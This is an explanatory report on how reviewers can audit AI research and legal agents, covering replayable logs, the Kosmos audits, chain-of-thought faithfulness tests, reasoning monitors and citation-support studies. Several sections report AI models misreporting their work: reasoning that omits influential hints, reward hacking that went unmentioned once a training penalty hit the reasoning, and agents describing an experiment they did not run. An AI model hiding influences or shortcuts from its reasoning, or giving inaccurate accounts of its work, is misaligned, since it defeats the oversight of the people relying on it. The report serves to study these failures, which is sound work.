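A reviewer can check a quotation in a memo against the statute it came from, but to check a calculated figure, they need to be able to run the calculation again. Suppose the employee in the example also claims unpaid commission, and the agent writes a short program that adds it up from a payroll spreadsheet. To repeat the calculation, the reviewer needs the spreadsheet as it was that day, the program, its settings and the versions of any software it relied on. The figure in the memo should link to the output of the run that produced it.

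Software can store a fingerprint of the spreadsheet, a short code computed from the file's contents, to confirm later that the file hasn't changed. Adeniji and colleagues stored one for their chemistry database in every trace, and their replay program rejects traces made with a different version of the database. When they replayed the recorded tool calls from 10,881 traces, they got the same outputs every time.

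Asking the agent to do the work again is much less reliable. The same researchers ran one model twice on 432 questions, using a setting meant to remove randomness. On 34 of them, it was right once and wrong once. The lawyer should therefore keep the program that produced the commission figure, since a new request might produce a different program.

Missing records are a common obstacle to review. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited their own research system, XCIENTIST, and three others in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. They checked whether claims about earlier work matched the cited sources, whether the code that ran matched the method described, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. In one kind of mismatch, an agent proposes an addition to an existing model but builds a replacement for it, then reports the result as if it had tested the addition.

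The counts for the three other systems add up to 344 checks, of which 14 found a confirmed mismatch and 172 could not be settled from the available records. For XCIENTIST, three of 362 checks found a mismatch and 26 could not be settled. Wang and colleagues designed XCIENTIST to keep such records, so it had an advantage in this audit. The result mainly shows that better record-keeping makes more claims checkable, and it does not show that the other systems' claims were false.

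A rerun can produce the right number without doing the calculation, for example if the program simply prints the expected commission figure. In *ReproBridge* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning results, AI auditors therefore inspected reruns whose numbers matched and rejected some as invalid. Two people reviewed 818 outcomes to test the auditors. One auditor, Codex, caught 79.5% of the results that the people judged invalid, and the other, Claude, caught 61.5%. More than 85% of each auditor's rejections were correct, so false alarms were less common than missed problems.

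A rerun also repeats any misunderstanding in the original program. If the contract pays commission on sales after refunds and the program ignores refunds, it will return the same wrong total every time. A second program helps only if it doesn't repeat the misunderstanding. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes checking research results with several different tools, but acknowledges that in the current version the same AI writes the instructions for all of them and could make the same mistake in each. It suggests having a different model or a person repeat the audit on a sample.

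### Kosmos, a system that links every statement

Kosmos, an "AI scientist" from Edison Scientific, applies these ideas on a large scale. A user supplies a dataset and a research objective, and teams of agents analyse the data and search the literature for up to 12 hours. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, according to the system's technical report, *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025). A shared store of findings records where each result came from. Every statement in the final reports cites either a paper or a Jupyter notebook, a document containing code and its output. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) call the reports "fully auditable" in a launch announcement, also titled *Kosmos*.

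To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists whether each was supported or refuted. The experts found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for synthesis, where Kosmos combined findings into an interpretation. Judging by the percentages, the sample had only 19 synthesis statements, 11 of them accurate, so the synthesis figure is rough. Even so, accuracy was lowest for the statements readers may care about most. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the errors partly to Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

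The experts didn't see the code or papers linked to the statements. They ran their own analyses or searched the literature instead. This was a reasonable test of whether the statements were true, but it didn't show how often a cited notebook supported its statement, or whether following the links would have helped a reader find the errors.

The number of links is also a problem. An average Kosmos report has three or four sections with about 25 claims each, or about 75 to 100 claims in total. If the audit's accuracy held, about 15 to 20 of these would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably evaluate the claims, so a scientist with relevant expertise would have to check them.

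In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) ran this kind of check on three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology. They rebuilt each analysis and compared its result with results from randomly chosen genes. One hypothesis was that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicted how strongly cells would respond to radiation. The data covered only four cell lines, and the correlation ran slightly in the wrong direction. About 76% of random five-gene sets produced a correlation at least as strong.

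Another hypothesis named two genes as predictors in breast cancer cells. One did no better than chance, but the other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes equalled. The third proposed a set of 12 genes for predicting the return of prostate cancer, with mixed results. Nusrat and Nusrat count one well-supported finding, one uncertain and one false. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, and the tests reused the data that Kosmos had analysed. But the DNA-repair case shows why a link to working code isn't enough, because the code could run correctly and still leave out the comparison that would have exposed the result as noise.

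Edison has since published little that would update the audit. *Accelerating Science at Scale* (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a company post from May, credits Kosmos with "80% reproducibility" but describes no new check of Kosmos's statements. The figure looks like the original 79.4%, which measured accuracy across all statements, including those from the literature.

The company has published a harder test of general-purpose models. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) gave 13 models the raw data and planned methods from 20 published biology studies, and a program compared their output files with the originals. The best model reproduced about half of the files. Across all models, the average score was 0.30 for files made directly from the raw data and 0.24 for those that needed three or more stages of analysis. These scores suggest that reviewers should look closely at results from long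 chains of calculations, though the test did not measure Kosmos itself. The test also supplied the methods, so it could not measure whether a model would have chosen the right analysis.

### What a complete log still leaves out

A log contains only what happened, so reviewers can't easily use it to work out what the agent should have done. It omits even the sources that the agent found but didn't open, unless the software saves the full list of search results.

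A search that the agent never made leaves no entry in the log, so a reviewer needs a separate list of what the agent should have done to notice the gap. Estes and colleagues propose comparing the log with the original request and flagging any requirement that the agent never acted on. A law firm could do the same with its research guide. If the guide lists the exceptions to California's ban on non-competes, software could flag that the agent never looked up the exception for people who sell a business. This works only for questions that someone thought to put on the list.

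Options that the agent never considered are even harder for a reviewer to notice. The agent might assume that the person in Los Angeles is an employee and never ask whether they also own part of the company. Running the agent several times may bring up different possibilities. Rodriques and Hinks say that they often run Kosmos more than once on the same objective because it tends to go down "rabbit holes". Differences between the runs give the reviewer new questions to ask, but the runs may agree only because the agent made the same assumption each time.

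A person who knows the field can also spot a missing option, but how much that helps depends on when they see the log. When Kosmos launched, scientists could not intervene during a run, so a scientist who thought of a missing analysis early on would have had to wait for the finished report before asking for it.

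## What the agent's written reasoning shows

The legal agent's written reasoning seems to explain what the action log can't, such as why the agent applied California law. It might read, "The contract specifies the home state's law, but the employee works in Los Angeles, so the clause may not be enforceable." The lawyer wants to know whether this thought led to the conclusion. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

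### Why the text can help without telling everything

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each of which depends on all the text before it. Once the model has written that the employee works in Los Angeles, it can use that line to generate the next, much as a person uses scratch paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on supervising AI by reading this text, argues that language models can do sophisticated multi-step reasoning only when they write it out.

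Each token the agent writes takes a large amount of numerical computation inside the model, and none of that has to appear in the written reasoning. Training may do little to encourage the model to report it. Developers often reward a model for reaching the right final answer, so a model that guesses correctly from a clue in the question gets the same reward as one that works the answer out, whether or not its reasoning mentions the clue.

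Newer model designs may leave even more reasoning unwritten. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the usual sequential thinking. If that is right, the argument that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems would be weaker for such models.

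### Raw reasoning, summaries and later justifications

A reviewer may see the agent's raw reasoning, a summary of it or a justification, and all three can appear under the same heading. Raw reasoning is what the model generated before its answer. A provider may replace it with a summary. A justification is an explanation written for the user, often after the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure how often this happens. In the non-compete example, the raw text might include "I can't tell whether the employee also owns part of the company, so I'll assume not". The summary might reduce this to a statement that the agent considered the exceptions.

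A justification, such as the agent's reply when the lawyer asks why it applied California law, is even further from the original work. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. Models can give coherent but misleading explanations, and the same model can give a different explanation when asked the same question again.

Many commercial products show at most a summary. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the "thinking" text its Claude models return is never the raw chain of thought, and many models return no such text by default. Claude Mythos Preview is one of these, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, and developers have to request the summaries. For Claude on Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *Extended thinking* says that a summariser model writes the text and that customers who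 need the full output of Claude 4 models must contact their account team. OpenAI's Codex, as described earlier, returns a short summary and an encrypted block.

A law firm whose vendor builds on these models therefore can't assume it will see raw reasoning. Researchers avoid this problem by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most of the findings below come from the raw reasoning of such models. A reviewer who has only a summary depends on the summariser as well as the model.

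### Testing with planted hints

To test faithfulness, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, so the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

On one question from Li and colleagues, a DeepSeek model correctly answered that Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem concerned pilgrimages. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured an answer about rebuilding trade routes, the model switched to that answer. If the model justified the new answer on historical grounds without mentioning the professor, its reasoning would be unfaithful, even if it sounded sensible.

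The best-known result comes from a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hints was longer than reasoning that mentioned them, so greater length did not indicate faithfulness. The study also examined models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward, and their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

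Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Depending on the model, influential hints were acknowledged 39.7% to 89.9% of the time. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%), followed by hints that appealed to someone's opinion (53.9%). A legal agent could meet both kinds of hint in ordinary work, such as last year's memo or a note in the file that the partner thinks the clause is enforceable.

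These rates depend on how the responses are classified. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The higher rates for some 2026 models therefore don't establish that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025.

A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the reasoning with the answer a user would see. It covered 10,506 responses in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

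| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A lawyer who read only the finished memo could therefore miss an influence that the raw reasoning would have shown. The exact shares are uncertain because Young searched for keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear for other reasons, especially in long reasoning. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint.

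More basically, hint tests cover only influences that a researcher has planted, and a person reviewing a real memo has no list of what might have influenced it. The tests may also become less useful as models improve, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), because researchers have nothing to measure once planted hints no longer influence a model. The paper quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness.

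### When the answer is settled

Another approach is to look inside the model while it reasons. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, to find out when each model settled on an answer and whether its written reasoning showed this at the time.

One study compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from its unfinished reasoning. The first used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activations. The second, forced answering, cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an answer immediately. In the third, another language model read only the text so far and reported which answer the reasoning had reached, if any.

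On questions that mostly required recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, well before the reader could identify an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as how much faster the probe improved than the reader, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat even on the harder science questions. Part of any lag comes from the study's design, because the reader could reply that there was no answer yet and had little incentive to work one out.

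In one recall question, about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to "recall" the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. In a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the probe's top answer was one that was right for Python 2 until the model wrote that Python 3 behaves differently. The text and the probe then both moved to the correct answer.

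Phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" are a weak guide to which kind of reasoning a reader is looking at. In DeepSeek-R1's responses to recall questions, these turning points were more common when the probe showed some doubt (0.045 per step), but they also appeared when it was confident throughout (0.020 per step).

It is also hard to tell from the text which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, defined the importance of a step as the change it makes to the chance of reaching the same final answer:

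*importance = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before it)*

Each probability comes from having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from that point. In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, a similar-looking step that uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

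Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the best achievable score. A model trained for the task did fairly well when the final answer was wrong but poorly when the answer was right. The reasoning came from small models, mostly working on maths problems, so the results may not apply to a large legal agent. Still, a lawyer who reads "let me double-check the governing law" can't tell from that sentence whether the check affected the memo.

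### Faithfulness is not the same as monitorability

A reviewer might not need a faithful account if the written reasoning still lets them catch the problem they are worried about. Reasoning is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect a given behaviour, so monitorability, unlike faithfulness, depends on who is reading.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) breaks monitorability into two parts that a language model can score. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored high on both. But reasoning can pass both tests and still be unfaithful. For example, a lawyer might follow every step from the statute to "void" and reach the same conclusion, even though the model's answer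 had been influenced by a note about which answer the client wanted.

Li and colleagues argue in their November 2026 paper that faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence. In one of their two case studies, models examined code for security flaws, and the researchers found a pattern in a DeepSeek model's activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. Removing that pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in between 5 and 11. This is some evidence that the step stated in the model's reasoning corresponds to something that affects its answer, though Li and colleagues don't treat it as full proof of faithfulness.

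A panel of three language models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The panel had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. For the same DeepSeek model, the panel's labels matched those of human experts only 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across the three models tested, the panel labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it accepted a detailed explanation of how hidden characters in text would make a program overflow its memory. The explanation was wrong because all the functions involved stop reading at the same character.

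The other case used hints that appealed to an expert's authority. A monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer all 22 times. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show whether reading the reasoning helped. Most of the reasoning (73%) mentioned the expert, but it remains unknown whether it described the hint's effect accurately, because seven attempts to locate that effect inside the model failed.

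The security study only partly supports faithfulness and the hint study leaves it unverified, so neither is a clean example of one property without the other. But they do support the narrower claim that testing one property can't replace testing the other. A vendor that advertises "transparent reasoning" because its monitor catches errors has shown only that the monitor works on cases like those it was tested on.

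### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes about its work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem.

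*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them without comment. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, it would take 126 at the end, about 46 without comment. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown and become harder to see.

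This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. But in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a likely reason the model stopped mentioning them. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Asking customers to rate an agent's reasoning is an obvious way for a company to improve its product, but training on those ratings could teach the agent to hide its assumptions. Lawyers might give low ratings to reasoning that includes "I haven't confirmed where the employee works, so I'll assume the home state." A model trained on those ratings could learn to confirm the location. It could also learn to make the same assumption without writing it down, which would get the same ratings with less work and leave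 the next lawyer without a warning. It is safer to reward the quality of the finished memo and the checks in the action log, and to leave the raw reasoning out of the reward. If customers find the reasoning hard to read, the company can improve a separate summary and keep the original for comparison.

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not remove all the pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that developers who read reasoning to find and fix exploitable training tasks may, over many training runs, still favour models whose reasoning reveals less. A company could have a similar effect by choosing the model version whose reasoning reviewers prefer.

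### Why incomplete reasoning is still worth reading

Written reasoning still has some value. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study of coding agents, found that a monitor that read the agents' reasoning could be far better at detecting reward hacking than one that was given only their actions and outputs.

Explanations can also help an observer predict what a model will do next. Mayne and colleagues had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

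*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain would be 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information other models lack. The main results concern explanations written for users, but raw reasoning led to the same conclusion.

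This doesn't contradict the doubts about introspection in *From Plausible to Actionable*, since an explanation can contain useful information about how a model generally decides without accurately reporting how it made a particular decision. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show how much a lawyer or physician would gain from the explanations.

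### Using the reasoning in a review

Written reasoning is most useful to a reviewer as a source of things to check. If the legal agent writes that it assumes the employee owns no part of the company, the lawyer can ask the client whether that is true. This check works whether or not the assumption influenced the memo, because the lawyer is checking a fact about the employee rather than how the model produced the memo. A reviewer can check a misread date or a case the agent disregarded for a bad reason in the same way, but people often fail to notice such errors.

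An omission from the reasoning is much weaker evidence. If the text never mentions the partner's opinion, the lawyer can't conclude that the opinion had no effect. A long, careful-sounding passage doesn't mean that the question was difficult or that the model was careful. Claims to have checked something need a matching log entry, as they do in closing reports.

The reasoning also shouldn't go into the client's file as the explanation of how the agent reached its conclusion. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a hypothetical university that uses an AI tutor. On their evidence, the university could use a monitor to flag answers swayed by appeals to authority, in cases like those tested, but it could not present the reasoning to students as an explanation of how the tutor reached its answer. A law firm can instead record the lawyer's own reasons for accepting the memo, with the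 legal authorities that support them.

A reviewer who suspects a particular influence can run their own hint test. The lawyer could remove the partner's note from the file, ask the agent the same question again and compare the conclusions. One changed answer might be chance, so the lawyer would need to run each version several times. If the agent usually finds the clause enforceable with the note and void without it, the note is probably influencing its conclusion, which the written reasoning might not mention.

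## From retrieved sources to cited claims

A lawyer who can't rely on an agent's written reasoning can still check its memo against the cited sources. For this to work, each citation has to lead to a passage that supports the claim beside it. The agent can cause a mismatch between claim and source when it searches, selects a passage, writes the sentence or attaches the citation.

### From search result to citation

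An agent mostly cites what its search tool returns. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. A web query returned about 5 to 14 links on average, depending on the platform, and the most common websites also differed. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. An agent's sources therefore depend partly on the choice of search tool, which the reviewer may know nothing about.

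An agent may cite a page without opening it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 100 words. An excerpt that short from a guide to California employment law could easily leave out an exception further down the page.

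An accurate excerpt can mislead by leaving out a qualification. Section 16600 begins "Except as provided in this chapter". If the agent quotes only the ban that follows, the reviewer sees the statute's exact words but no sign of the exceptions.

When the model writes a sentence from retrieved passages, the sentence may go further than the passages support. Singha Roy and colleagues call this "smoothing" and describe three common forms. The model may combine findings that no source combines, extend a result beyond the conditions in which it held, or use phrases such as "definitively proves" for an unsettled question. In the non-compete memo, "California law voids this clause wherever the employee signed it" would be smoothing because there are competing interpretations of section 16600.5.

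Finally, the model may attach the wrong citation or none. In the study by Amani and colleagues, the citation immediately after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. For other claims, the support was in a different citation in the same answer, or in a page the agent had retrieved but not cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the agent retrieved.

Invented links made up only 1% to 2% of citations, so a tool that checks only whether a source exists would miss most of these problems. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, which compares a reference's title, authors, venue and year with scholarly records. The tool can catch a fabricated paper, but it doesn't test whether a real paper supports the claim.

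### Three ways to attach a citation

The simplest method is for the model to insert citations as it writes. This takes a single pass, but according to *C²-Cite* (2026) it depends on the model following the citation format precisely. The system can also write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, which takes more computation. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) found that citing during writing gave more precise citations but covered fewer claims than adding them afterwards.

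A citation added afterwards can be good evidence for a claim, but it doesn't show where the claim came from. The model may have written the sentence from its training and then found a page that seemed to fit. Sometimes no such page is available. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes tests in which software gave models up to three more attempts when a citation was invalid. On one set of questions, the retries failed about 40% of the time, possibly because the documents contained no explicit evidence to quote. The models also favoured earlier documents. On a set of biomedical questions with five documents each, they cited only the first two 81.8% of the time.

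In the third method, software produces the quotation. Anthropic's *Citations*, the developer documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes this method. The developer supplies the documents, and the software splits them into sentences. As the model writes, it marks the sentences it relies on. The software then copies those sentences from the document and returns them with their positions. If a document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the model answers that the grass is green, the citation gives the first sentence and its character range, 0 to 20.

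For PDFs, the software returns page numbers, and it can't cite scans without extractable text. Those page numbers may also differ from the ones a court expects in a pinpoint citation.

In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The guarantee is plausible because the software copies the quoted text, so the model can't misquote it. But it applies only to the citations the model makes. In the current version, Anthropic tells developers who extract data this way to check that every field has a citation, because the system doesn't guarantee one.

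The feature is attractive for legal software. Thomson Reuters, whose legal and tax assistant CoCounsel runs on Claude, said it had built its own citation system but found it hard to maintain. Anthropic published this customer statement when it launched the feature.

### Why an exact quotation may not support the claim

A valid pointer guarantees that the quoted text is in the supplied document. It doesn't guarantee that the document is current or authoritative, that the quotation includes the necessary context, or that it supports the claim. If the memo states that section 16600 voids the clause and exposes the employer to a penalty, an exact quotation from section 16600 would support only the claim that the clause is void.

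This kind of partial support is common. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four American clinical guidelines and asked them 222 questions about heart disease risk and diabetes. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked that the quotation appeared in the guideline, and an AI judge assessed whether it fully supported the claim. The judge was given only the question, the claim and the quotation, much like a clinician without time to open the source.

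Claude Opus 5 provided at least one exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5.4 did so for 98.3% of its claims, and the quotations fully supported 75.6%. For almost all of the remaining claims from both models, the quotations supported some details but not others.

When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Most of its claims therefore had evidence in the material it had read, but it had quoted too little of it. The questions were synthetic, and each came from a particular part of a guideline, so finding the evidence was probably easier than in ordinary clinical work.

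### Working links, relevant pages and supported facts

On the open web, the agent has to find the sources as well as quote them. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The 130 research questions came from two public benchmarks. Software extracted each claim with its link and fetched the page, and each pair then went through three tests:

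1. Working link: does the address return readable content?
2. Relevant page: does the page cover the same topic as the claim?
3. Supported fact: does the page back the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates?

Software tested whether the links worked, and an AI judge assessed whether the pages were relevant and whether they supported the cited facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links worked more than 94% of the time and pages were relevant more than 80% of the time. But the share of supported facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A lawyer who opens a link and finds a page about California non-competes has therefore confirmed that the link works and the page is on topic, but not that the page supports the claim.

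The three open models produced a cited report for 17% to 40% of questions, compared with 83% to 100% for the others.

A second experiment varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, for two of the models.

| Maximum tool calls | Facts supported, GPT-5.4 | Facts supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
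| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42 points. Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that the models become worse at matching facts to sources as the number of sources grows. Another possible explanation is that an agent that searches for longer writes more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The paper gives no sample sizes for this test, and some may have been small. For example, the 80.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 could be four claims out of five.

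### How far to trust those figures

A claim can fail the support test and still be true. The judge gave a score of zero if the page contradicted the claim, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. This is a reasonable way to measure citation support, because readers can't check a claim against a page that doesn't mention it. But we can't tell from GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% in the main test how many of its claims were wrong.

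Some of the failures may come from the method. If a passage had a citation only at the end, the software also applied it to every uncited sentence before it. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the earlier ones would have been counted as failures.

The researchers also cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for the relevance test. The paper doesn't specify whether they did the same for the support test. If they did, the judge would have marked evidence further down the page as absent. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges that couldn't see the source flagged 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong, compared with 25% to 57% for judges that could, and using a stronger model didn't make up the difference. A shortened page should affect the scores less than a missing one, but it could still lower them.

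The number of questions is also unclear. Every model's success rate matches a whole number of questions out of 30, and some of the rates, such as 83.3%, can't come from 130 questions.

The AI judge is another source of uncertainty. The researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions but reported no rate of agreement. Several of them later tested eight AI judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, with labels that a person had reviewed. In that study, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, scored the judges as follows:

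*F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)*

Here *TP* is the number of good citations the judge accepted, *FP* the number of bad ones it accepted and *FN* the number of good ones it rejected. A perfect judge would score 1. On factual support, the eight judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75. The test was deliberately hard, since only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. Judges with similar scores also differed in leniency, so a different judge could have raised or lowered all the percentages in the original study.

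AI judges can agree with human annotators more often on other material. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three AI judges agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims. The exact support rates in *Cited but Not Verified* therefore deserve caution. Its broader finding, that relevant pages often don't support the specific claim they are cited for, is more secure because other studies found the same pattern with different methods.

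None of the three tests checks whether the source is reliable. A false claim could pass all of them by citing an outdated blog post that makes the same mistake. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the whole chain, from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

### Results for newer models

Newer models have replaced those that Onweller and colleagues tested. Later studies use different measures, so they can't show whether the 39% to 77% range has improved, but they show that the problem remains. The evidence includes Claude Opus 5's results on clinical guidelines and the study of smoothing, which covers several other recent models.

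To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues had one AI agent search all of a report's cited documents for evidence that supported a claim, and another search them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat claims that score 3 or more as materially misleading. On one set of research questions, the share of such claims was about 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator gave only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored 3 or more a score in that range.

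In one flagged claim, an agent wrote that AI systems that keep learning should protect old knowledge in a "soft and probabilistic" way rather than freeze it permanently, but the cited documents included evidence that freezing also works. A citation checker that looked only for supporting evidence could have passed this claim.

The researchers then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited and instructed them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced the share much less.

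This result complicates the information overload explanation, because both models did better when given much more text. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within any one system, reports with more citations were hardly any worse. Smoothing isn't the same as failing to support a fact, so overload could still explain the fall in the tool-call experiment. But limiting an agent to a few searches may not fix its citations, and making it read the sources it has already found may help more.

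### Which part of the system introduces the error

Many research agents are really teams of agents. A "searcher" condenses web pages, a "researcher" turns the results into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the origin of citation errors in three open-source systems of this kind. They compared what each component wrote with what it had received, and sorted the errors into four types:

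- Hallucination: the material the component received doesn't fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input: the sentence relies on material that arrived without a citation.
- Uncited output: the material had a citation, but the component dropped it.
- Insufficient citations: the component kept some of the necessary citations but not all of them.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, the strongest of the three systems, the citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed one. The researchers traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of all the errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. For example, the orchestrator paraphrased a note about a Berkshire Hathaway shareholder letter but left out the link. A reviewer would see an unsupported claim even though the system had found the right source.

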